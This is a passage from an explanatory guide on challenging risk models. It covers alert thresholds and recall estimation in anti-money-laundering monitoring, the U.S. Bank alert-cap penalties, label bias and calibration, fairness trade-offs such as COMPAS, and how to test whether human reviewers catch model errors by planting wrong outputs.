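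Estimating how many suspicious customers the system still misses is much harder. Suppose the bank reviews a random 300 of the 95,000 customers who remain unflagged after the change and finds none suspicious. The 95% upper limit on the suspicious share is then about 1%, as it was for the payment app transactions in the earlier example. As many as 950 suspicious customers could therefore remain, and since the system catches 750, its recall could be as low as 44%. The true number remaining in this example is 250, and 45% of random samples of 300 would contain none of them. When a sample of *n* files contains no suspicious customers, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. To show that no more than 250 remain, the bank would therefore need to review about 1,140 files and find none suspicious, which would cost £57,000.

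Reviewers find more suspicious customers near the threshold, but a bank that samples only there learns little about its recall. Suppose the bank reviews 300 of the 5,000 unflagged customers with the highest scores and 300 of the other 90,000. If the first group contains 150 suspicious customers and the second contains 100, the first sample should find about nine and the second will probably find none. The first result is good evidence about whether to lower the threshold again. But if the second sample finds none, the bank could still be missing up to about 900 suspicious customers in that group, so it knows little more about its recall than before.

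The two results also need weighting by group size. Applying 3% to the 5,000 customers and zero to the 90,000 gives an estimate of 150 missed customers, with a wide margin of error because of the second group. Pooling the files instead would give a rate of 1.5% (nine suspicious files out of 600) and a misleading estimate of about 1,400 missed customers among the 95,000.

Sampling cases near the threshold is unlikely to reveal a type of crime that the model doesn't recognise, because the people committing it may have very low scores. A challenger can look for them in sources that don't depend on the score, such as police enquiries, staff referrals and frauds that customers report. If many of the people in those sources scored near zero, moving the threshold slightly won't help, and the model needs new inputs or labels.

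Criminals who know a threshold can stay below it. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split larger sums into smaller deposits, and banks set confidential alert thresholds below that amount. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) tested whether launderers had discovered the confidential thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. If they had, unusually many transactions should have fallen just below a threshold, and that cluster should have shifted when the bank moved the threshold. The distribution did not change. This is reassuring, but it covers only one bank, and a few well-informed launderers would barely affect the distribution. A challenger can make the same comparison before and after any threshold change, allowing for people's tendency to pay in round numbers.

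### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, kept its thresholds for years after its own tests had shown that they were too high. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank ran 22 rules over its transactions and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) also describes a second tool, which scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set that tool to produce a fixed number of alerts too. It cut the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

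From 2007 the bank tested its queries by having investigators review a sample of cases just below the limits. In November 2011 staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions in those samples had led to a suspicious activity report, a bank's formal report to the authorities. The Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%. At a rate of 50%, the cost rule justifies leaving such cases unreviewed only if catching one is worth less than about twice the cost of a review. US law also required the bank to report any transaction of $5,000 or more that it had reason to suspect, so saving money on reviews was not a legal defence for failing to report.

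Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the results revealed a problem it was failing to address. The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee had noted that the number of alerts under review was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and the OCC had warned the bank several times against matching its monitoring to its staffing.

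The people who ran the tests had the technical skill to find the fault but not the standing to get it corrected. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation that employees had prepared for the chief executive. Validation was no safeguard either, because the manager of the monitoring system wrote it himself, and a colleague signed it after reading the documents and being assured that he was not validating anything.

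In 2014 senior managers hired a consultant, who examined 68 accounts that the queries had flagged but the caps had excluded. The consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 50%, but even 28% is far too high for cases that nobody was going to review. The consultant also criticised a rule that stopped queries from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. FinCEN estimates that this rule suppressed about 6,900 worthwhile alerts, based on a review of just three queries.

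The bank later re-examined several six-month periods, which produced more than 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports covering over $700 million in suspicious activity. Only part of this was due to the thresholds. Alert suppression accounted for 1,528 of the reports and about $318 million, while most of the remaining value came from high-risk customers whom the bank had failed to identify properly. The look-back produced only about one report for every 11 alerts, far below the 50% in the earlier tests. The groups of cases differed, but the contrast suggests that the yield just below a threshold may not hold further down.

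FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, part of which the bank could satisfy through its parent company's settlement with prosecutors. The parent agreed to forfeit $528 million. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. It noted that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

### Thresholds that differ by segment

A single threshold can be wrong when the same figure means different things for different customers. Weekly cash deposits of £8,000 may be normal for a corner shop but highly unusual for a student, so banks often divide customers into segments and set a separate threshold for each. They have less reason to do this when the threshold applies to a probability. If the costs are the same across segments and the scores are calibrated within each one, the cost rule gives every segment the same threshold.

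A challenger checks segment thresholds by comparing the yield, or the share of reviews that find a suspicious customer, close to each one. Suppose the lowest-scoring alerts for personal customers yield 2%, while unflagged business customers just below their threshold yield 12%. Moving 1,000 reviews from the first group to the second would catch about 100 more suspicious customers without extra staff. Comparing average precision in the two segments would not reveal this gain.

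Dividing customers into segments also creates problems. In a segment of 200 customers, only two lie above the 99th percentile, so one unusual customer can shift the threshold considerably. A launderer who registers as a cash business may get a higher limit than one who registers as a consultant. A bank with 20 rules and 15 segments has 300 thresholds to justify and maintain.

Setting separate thresholds by ethnicity or sex may be unlawful, because it treats people differently on those grounds. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database software, at a threshold of 0.9, the software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A separate threshold for each ethnic group could bring those rates closer together, but would carry that legal risk. The usual alternatives are a single threshold at which the errors are acceptable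 for every group, or a better model.

### What a threshold record should contain

Without a written record, staff can't tell whether a threshold was chosen carefully or just typed in during testing. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force chose a threshold for cameras that scan crowds for people on a watchlist. The force stopped using the system after one study found that it identified Black men more reliably than other groups, and waited for a second study. That study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63.

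Essex also sought advice from Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who compared thresholds of 55 and 51. He advised that a threshold of 51 would bring 1.7% more identifications but 0.23% more false alarms, and that the gain was not necessarily worth it. He also advised that a threshold above 55 risked missing dangerous offenders. Essex chose 55 and promised to monitor the results.

The account covers the reasons, the evidence and the rejected alternatives, but not what the percentages refer to. If 0.23% is a share of all faces scanned, a threshold of 51 would add 23 false alerts per 10,000 faces, when the national limit is fewer than 10 in total. If 0.23% is a relative increase in false alerts, that threshold would add almost none. Staff would need the underlying counts to judge whether the trade-off was reasonable.

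For the bank in the example, a record could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Flag customers at 0.05 or above, because a review costs £50 and a catch avoids about £1,000 |
| Data | One month of scores for 100,000 customers; 200 reviewed files from just below the old threshold, 16 of them suspicious; the source of the £1,000 estimate |
| Alternatives rejected | 0.10, because it leaves out customers who yield about 8%; 0.02, because the added customers yield about 3% |
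| Approver | The head of financial crime, with the date and the challenger's written comments |
| Triggers for review | A quarterly sample below the threshold yields more than 5%; monthly alerts change by a quarter; the developers retrain the model; costs change; a year passes |

The approver should not be someone rewarded for keeping the review budget down. Each trigger also needs a deadline and a named person who has to respond, since U.S. Bank had test results for about five years and still kept its caps. Finally, the challenger should compare the record with the value in the live system, because the system could be running at 0.50 even if the record makes a good case for 0.05.

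## Reading scores and alerts in context

Even when an organisation has chosen its threshold well, staff can misread the cases that cross it. If a bank's model scores a customer 0.8 for money laundering, an analyst may read that as an 80% chance that the customer is a criminal. Before accepting that reading, a challenger needs to know what outcome the model was trained to predict and whether its scores are probabilities.

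### What the score predicts

Few money-laundering cases reach court, so developers usually train models on the suspicious activity reports that firms have filed. A high score from such a model means that the case resembles those that investigators reported, not that the customer laundered money.

In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained models on claims from Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. Their laundering label covers 148 claims that Fremtind refused and reported to the authorities between 2020 and 2025. According to public court records, none of these led to a prosecution for money laundering. The strength of the evidence varied. In one case, a damaged sports car matched a vehicle listed as stolen, while another case relied mainly on a customer's finances. The roughly 2.5 million "legitimate" claims are those that nobody had investigated.

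The model best at finding laundering was trained on a broader label, which added 3,382 claims that staff had investigated for fraud. It placed about 65% of laundering cases near the top of its ranking, compared with 53% for a model trained on the laundering label alone. But its score estimates whether a claim resembles any of the investigated ones, not the chance of laundering.

Both "suspicious" and "not suspicious" labels can be wrong. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that investigators who face many false alerts may report a transaction out of caution. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) warns that the "not suspicious" labels are especially unreliable. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard schemes. Tests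 on such labels favour models that catch the crimes that investigators already recognise.

A challenger can calculate how much these errors matter. In the earlier example, 500 of the bank's 2,000 alerts were correct, so precision was 25%. Suppose "correct" only meant that an investigator filed a report. If 100 of those reports were filed only as a precaution, precision would be 20%. If investigators had also wrongly cleared 200 of the other 1,500 customers, precision would rise to 30%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. To narrow the range, experienced investigators can re-review a sample of reported and cleared cases without seeing the original decisions.

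The label may also measure something different from what the organisation cares about. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a benefit claim as a stand-in for fraud, although many inaccuracies are honest mistakes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome better than one it should not be predicting, such as race. In a university admissions example, the test showed that the model predicted the acceptable outcome better than it predicted gender, but did not show the same for race. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is predicting race, but it is a reason to re-examine the label.

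### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of a misleading label comes from US healthcare. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra support, such as help from dedicated nurses. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that the most expensive patients had the greatest needs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

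Comparing the scores with actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. Scores that predicted cost accurately therefore understated how much care Black patients needed.

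The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows which patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

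Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients above the cut-off. A more widely quoted rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, but the manufacturer found the same bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. When the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the bias fell by 84%. These results come from a product from a decade ago and don't show how current ones behave.

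Later researchers have used the same data to study labels more generally. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) found that a different algorithm could reduce the disparity without losing accuracy at predicting health. This did not hold for accuracy at predicting cost, so whether reducing the disparity lowers accuracy can depend on the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reported that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased label, which suggests that an organisation could compare labels before building a full model.

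Adding inputs to a model can also make it worse if the label it predicts is misleading. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but may have committed fewer offences. Adding the neighbourhood to a model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime. A developer who shows only that an input improves measured performance has not ruled this out.

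*AI health literacy* suggests that compliance teams may not have known enough about fairness measures to audit the healthcare algorithm. The decisive check was fairly simple, though. It took people with equal scores and compared them on an outcome that the algorithm was not trained to predict. A bank could likewise compare customers with equal scores by how often the police later enquired about them, though police attention may itself be uneven.

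### Probabilities, ranks and other scales

A score of 80 might mean an 80% probability, a rank above 80% of other customers, or 80 points on a vendor's own scale. A rank shows which customers are riskier than others, but not how risky each one is.

A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability either. Goldar and colleagues left many legitimate claims out of their data and adjusted the weight of suspicious ones in training. Each step can make raw scores differ from the rates staff would see in practice, as with the rebalanced data described earlier.

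To test calibration, a challenger sorts past cases into score bands and compares the average predicted probability in each band with the share of cases that turned out positive. The invented example below covers 10,000 loans with known outcomes.

| Score band | Loans | Average prediction | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 240 | 4% |
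| 5% to 20% | 2,500 | 10% | 250 | 250 | 10% |
| 20% to 50% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 220 | 22% |
| Above 50% | 500 | 60% | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9.1% | 910 | 910 | 9.1% |

The model ranks borrowers well, since the actual default rate rises from each band to the next. The AUC is about 0.73 even if we treat all loans within a band as tied. The model also predicts the total number of defaults exactly. But it is badly calibrated, which neither the AUC nor the total reveals. The safest-looking borrowers default four times as often as predicted, and the riskiest-looking ones default much less often than predicted. A lender that set interest rates from these scores would undercharge the first group and overcharge the second.

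Some gaps are due to chance. If a band contains *n* independent cases with an average prediction of *p*, the number of positive cases will typically vary by about

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

and a gap of more than twice that is unlikely to be luck. In the top band, the typical variation is about 11 defaults and the gap is 100. If the band held only 20 loans, with 12 predicted defaults and 8 actual ones, the gap of 4 would be less than twice the typical variation of 2.2. Loans aren't fully independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once, so a single bad year can produce a larger gap even if the model was sound.

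Staff also have to make the comparison separately for important groups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out across groups. SCORE2, a tool that predicts the risk of heart disease, was calibrated for four regions of Europe, but *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that it performed worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and those of non-Dutch origin.

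A bank that monitors for money laundering can't check calibration for most of its customers unless it reviews random samples of those it didn't flag. Otherwise, it has outcomes only for the score bands above its alert threshold.

### What the base rate does to an alert

Alerts become less reliable when the problem becomes rarer, even if the system works as well as before, as the formula for precision implies. In the bank example, precision would fall if the number of suspicious customers dropped from 1,000 to 200 while recall stayed at 50% and the false positive rate at about 1.5%.

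| | 1,000 suspicious | 200 suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 500 | 100 |
| False alerts | 1,500 | 1,512 |
| All alerts | 2,000 | 1,612 |
| Precision | 25% | 6% |

The number of correct alerts has fallen by 80%, but analysts' work has fallen by only 19%.

Precision can also fall for a more worrying reason. Suppose there are still 1,000 suspicious customers, but most have learned to avoid detection and recall has dropped to 10%. The bank then gets 100 correct alerts and 1,500 false ones. Its monthly report would look almost the same as in the right-hand column, with 1,600 alerts instead of 1,612 and a precision of 6%. But the system would be missing 900 suspicious customers instead of 100.

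Reviewing a random sample of 300 unflagged customers would help distinguish the two. If 900 suspicious customers remain undetected, the sample has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If only 100 remain, the chance is about 26%. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that suspicious customers really had become rarer.

When the base rate is very low, even a good model produces mostly false alerts. Goldar and colleagues' best model selected between 2% and 6% of claims and found nearly two thirds of laundering cases, about 16 times as many as random selection would find. Yet its average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was only 2.3%. If it did equally well on all 2.5 million claims, staff who reviewed the top 4% would examine about 100,000 claims to find fewer than 100 laundering cases. The reviews might still be worthwhile because they would also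 find other fraud, but a manager who saw only the two-thirds figure would greatly overestimate the chance that a typical alert was a laundering case.

### The uncertainty of a single score

Even a well-calibrated score of 0.2 describes a group of people, about a fifth of whom are suspicious, and the model cannot identify which ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes this explicit by treating people with the same recorded data as indistinguishable to the model, however much they differ in reality.

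A customer's score can change with more data even if the first score was well calibrated. Suppose 1,000 business customers score 0.2 and 200 of them are suspicious. The bank then records whether each business has real premises, and finds that 175 of the 500 without premises are suspicious, compared with 25 of the 500 with them. A new model could correctly score the first group at 0.35 and the second at 0.05. An analyst who visits a business to check its premises may therefore have good reason to depart from the original score.

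The score also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A model might give 0.2 because 2,000 of 10,000 similar customers were suspicious, or because 2 of 10 were. The 95% range for the true rate is about 19% to 21% in the first case and about 3% to 56% in the second. Most systems show the analyst 0.2 either way. A challenger can ask the developers how many comparable cases the training data contained, and whether models retrained with different random seeds give the customer similar scores.

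A low score is especially weak evidence when a case is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a bank starts serving dealers in a new kind of digital asset, and its model's training data contains no examples of money laundering through such a business. A low score then means only that the dealer doesn't resemble known launderers.

The absence of an alert may be weak evidence that a new dealer is legitimate. In the earlier figures, an ordinary customer has a 1% chance of being suspicious before scoring and about a 0.5% chance if the system raises no alert. If the system catches only 5% of launderers among the new dealers, with the same base rate and false positive rate, the absence of an alert lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.96%. Recording the dealer as "low risk" would be misleading. The bank should instead mark such cases as outside the range of the model's training data and send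 a sample for manual review until it has enough outcomes to judge the scores.

### When fairness measures conflict

When groups have different base rates, two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

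Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. In the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If *b* is a group's base rate, *r* recall and *q* precision, the false positive rate is

$$f=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-q}{q}\times r$$

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table applies the formula to two groups of 1,000 people with the base rates from Broward County, assuming 60% precision and 60% recall for both.

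| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 306 | 234 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 204 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score to be the same in both groups for people who turn out positive and for people who turn out negative. Scores can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even coming close to meeting them requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to scores that people assign.

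When groups have different base rates, an organisation has to decide which kind of equality matters more. That depends partly on what happens to the people it flags. If a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, people in Group A who would not reoffend would serve about two months longer on average than their counterparts in Group B. Where a flag brings help, as in the healthcare programme, people lose out when the system misses them, so differences in recall matter more.

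The base rates themselves may be misleading. Courts observe arrests, not crimes, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* warns that heavier policing can distort arrest records. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a model can be perfectly calibrated for arrest and still overstate that group's risk of offending. Similarly, the healthcare scores were calibrated for cost but not for illness.

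A challenger should ask for the number of cases, the base rate, the calibration table, precision, recall and the false positive rate for each group, all at the threshold in use. The organisation should also be able to name the measure it prioritised, the person who approved that choice and the harm it is meant to limit. Developers sometimes dismiss any difference in error rates by citing proofs that different base rates can make some differences unavoidable. The challenger can check this by calculating how large a gap in false positive rates the base rates would produce if precision and recall were equal across groups. The developers need another explanation for anything beyond that.

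### Questions for a management report

Suppose a monthly report to the risk committee states that the system raised 1,600 alerts, 20% fewer than last month, and that its recall is 68%. Neither figure shows whether the bank is catching more crime or less. Before the committee relies on them, a challenger should ask:

- How many customers did the system score, and how many should it have scored?
- What counts as a correct alert, and has that changed? At Fremtind, staff used the code for inconclusive fraud investigations more often over time, which could look like a rise in fraud.
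- How many of the 1,600 alerts were correct, and how does that compare with last month?
- Did anyone change the threshold, the model or the suppression rules?
- What did reviewers find when they sampled unflagged customers, and how did they choose the sample?
- Which cases does the 68% cover, and do they include any that the system had not flagged?
- How many positive cases is it based on? *KONTOGRAPH* had only 44 confirmed positives in its test data. Catching 30 of 44 gives a recall of 68%, but the 95% range is about 53% to 80%.
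- What are the results for each main product and customer group, including any that are new since the developers trained the model?

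## Checking whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Having a person review a model's outputs helps only if that person notices the wrong ones. When a challenger shows that a model makes mistakes, its owners often reply that someone reviews every output before anyone acts on it. This review is a control, like a sanctions rule or a daily record count, and it can fail for years while the paperwork looks complete. According to Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, the fundamental requirement of oversight is the ability to detect failures. They warn that a person who just approves a predetermined result gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight.

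Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. An analyst might close a case because the system scored it 0.1, even though the customer has just reported the payment as stolen. An analyst might also do nothing because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to dismiss a system's outputs even when they are right.

### Experiments with AI advice

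Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants had earlier done a timed adding task and a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well they chose.

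About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when it rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but on average they earned no more than colleagues who worked alone. Professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as others followed the fair one, and it still changed who got the job or the loan. Those working alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men, so reviewers can ignore most of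 a model's useful advice and still adopt its bias.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists relied on AI far more heavily. Twenty-seven radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the AI was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Part of each gap may exist because correct ratings helped readers, since there is no figure here for readers working alone. People may also follow wrong advice whatever its source. In another experiment, humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI, and wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label.

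*Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists, recorded each expert's estimate of the share of tumour cells in tissue before and after they saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the advice left the experts with nine fewer correct answers than they had reached alone.

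A larger trial was more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI assistance, accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations and improved in more.

To challenge an AI system, staff need to know what share of its errors reviewers catch. The 38 switches in 560 assessments (7%) and the 0.6% don't show what share the experts caught, because both are percentages of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers who accept every error still follow wrong advice in only 1% of cases.

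Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias than people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, while all four that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though, as the radiologists show. Scepticism alone isn't enough either. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice less often than the public (3.9% against 9.0%), but were no more willing to accept correct advice.

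These results do not establish whether explanations help. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, every professional who had an AI also saw how each characteristic had affected its rating, so the experiment could not compare AI ratings with and without explanations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews earlier studies that found explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more.

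The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An organisation therefore can't rely on a figure from a hospital or a laboratory, and has to test its own reviewers.

### The dispute over human oversight

Many laws and official policies, including the EU's AI Act, rely on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies, most of them concerned with government. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concludes that none of these approaches reliably protects people. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff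 to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and both the technology's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the system, and the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If managers trust a model so little that they want frequent overrides, Green argues, they should improve it or stop using it. He proposes requiring government agencies to publish evidence that human review works and win public approval before they adopt an algorithm.

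Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone, and there are good reasons to keep reviewers. A reviewer may know something the model doesn't, such as that a large deposit came from a house sale. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk model's errors. Customers who dispute a decision also need someone with the authority to change it. Bank supervisors still expect human oversight. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers provide enough of it, including for repetitive back-office work.

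In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, considered checking outputs one by one an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

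The FSB's June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), still lists human approval of every decision as an option where accuracy matters more than speed, but it also suggests that firms assess whether their reviewers are effective. A challenger can sensibly take the same position. An organisation can keep its reviewers, but it shouldn't rely on them to make up for a faulty model until it has measured how many errors they catch.

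### What an override rate leaves out

The figure organisations most often have is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. Suppose a lender's model recommends approving or refusing 10,000 loan applications a month. Staff review every recommendation and override 200, or 2%. Managers might conclude that the model is nearly always right and that staff correct it when it isn't.

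The same 2% could come from two very different situations.

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Good model, alert reviewers | Poor model, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers override | 180 | 150 |
| Right ones that reviewers override | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 900 |

If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers override and *w* the share of right ones that they override, the override rate is

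$$o = e\,c + (1-e)\,w$$

A bank that knows only *o* has one equation with three unknowns. Checking whether the overrides were correct is of limited help, because 90% of them are correct with the good model and 75% with the poor one. Most of the difference between the two models is in the 9,800 recommendations that reviewers accepted.

Setting a target for the override rate would make the rate less informative. Green notes that European and UK guidance treats a decision as effectively automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Reviewers who know this can raise their override rate by rejecting correct recommendations.

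### Planting wrong outputs

The challenger measures *c* directly by planting errors. Suppose the lender adds 100 wrong recommendations to the month's queue and reviewers catch 15. Reviewers are then missing about 85% of errors, so the 2% override rate no longer looks reassuring. The 95% range for the catch rate is about 9% to 23%, which is poor even at the upper end.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the model makes. If a second check finds that 150 of the 200 genuine overrides were correct, and reviewers catch 15% of errors, the model made about 150 ÷ 0.15 = 1,000 wrong recommendations. Allowing for uncertainty in the catch rate, the range is about 650 to 1,600. This assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. If the planted errors were more obvious, the model made more errors than this estimate.

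These planted cases test what reviewers do with the records they receive, while the earlier ones test whether records reach the queue. The challenger can take closed files whose correct answer is well established and reverse the model's recommendation. The score and explanation have to match the false recommendation, or reviewers may notice the mismatch instead of the error. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the planted cases and removes them before anyone acts on them. Planting some correct outputs from similar files also gives an estimate of *w*.

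Planted errors should be rare enough not to change how people work. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the ratings were wrong. Reviewers who rarely see an error may look less carefully. The lender's 100 planted cases make up about 1% of its queue. Staff can know that the tests take place without knowing when.

The errors should also include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that hiring managers at some employers using automated recruitment tools weighed up the successful candidates but could reject low-scoring ones with a click. If the lender's reviewers caught 14 of 50 wrong approvals and one of 50 wrong refusals, the total of 15 would hide how little review refused applicants were getting.

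These tests measure the process better than they measure individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would see about ten planted errors. A reviewer who catches 15% of errors on average has a 20% chance of missing all ten, so a score of zero is weak evidence of carelessness.

Official support for the method is fairly recent and loosely worded. *Human review*, part of an ICO audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

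### Second reviews, first judgements and time

In a blind second review, which needs no planted errors, another reviewer examines a random sample of accepted recommendations without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. A sample of 300 would contain, on average, fewer than one wrong recommendation with the good model in the table and about 26 with the poor one. A disagreement doesn't prove an error, since two careful people often differ on a borderline loan. The challenger can have pairs of reviewers judge some files without the model to see how often they normally disagree. The challenger can also ask a senior colleague to settle the disputed cases.

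Another test is to have reviewers record a decision before they see the score, as the pathologists did. The lender can then count how often reviewers changed a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the score, and how often they did the reverse. Green cites evidence that this sequence can also improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. A lender could do this by sending a file to a second person whenever the first reviewer's decision differs from the model's. Since a full review takes longer than approving a recommendation, the lender may want to try this on a random sample first.

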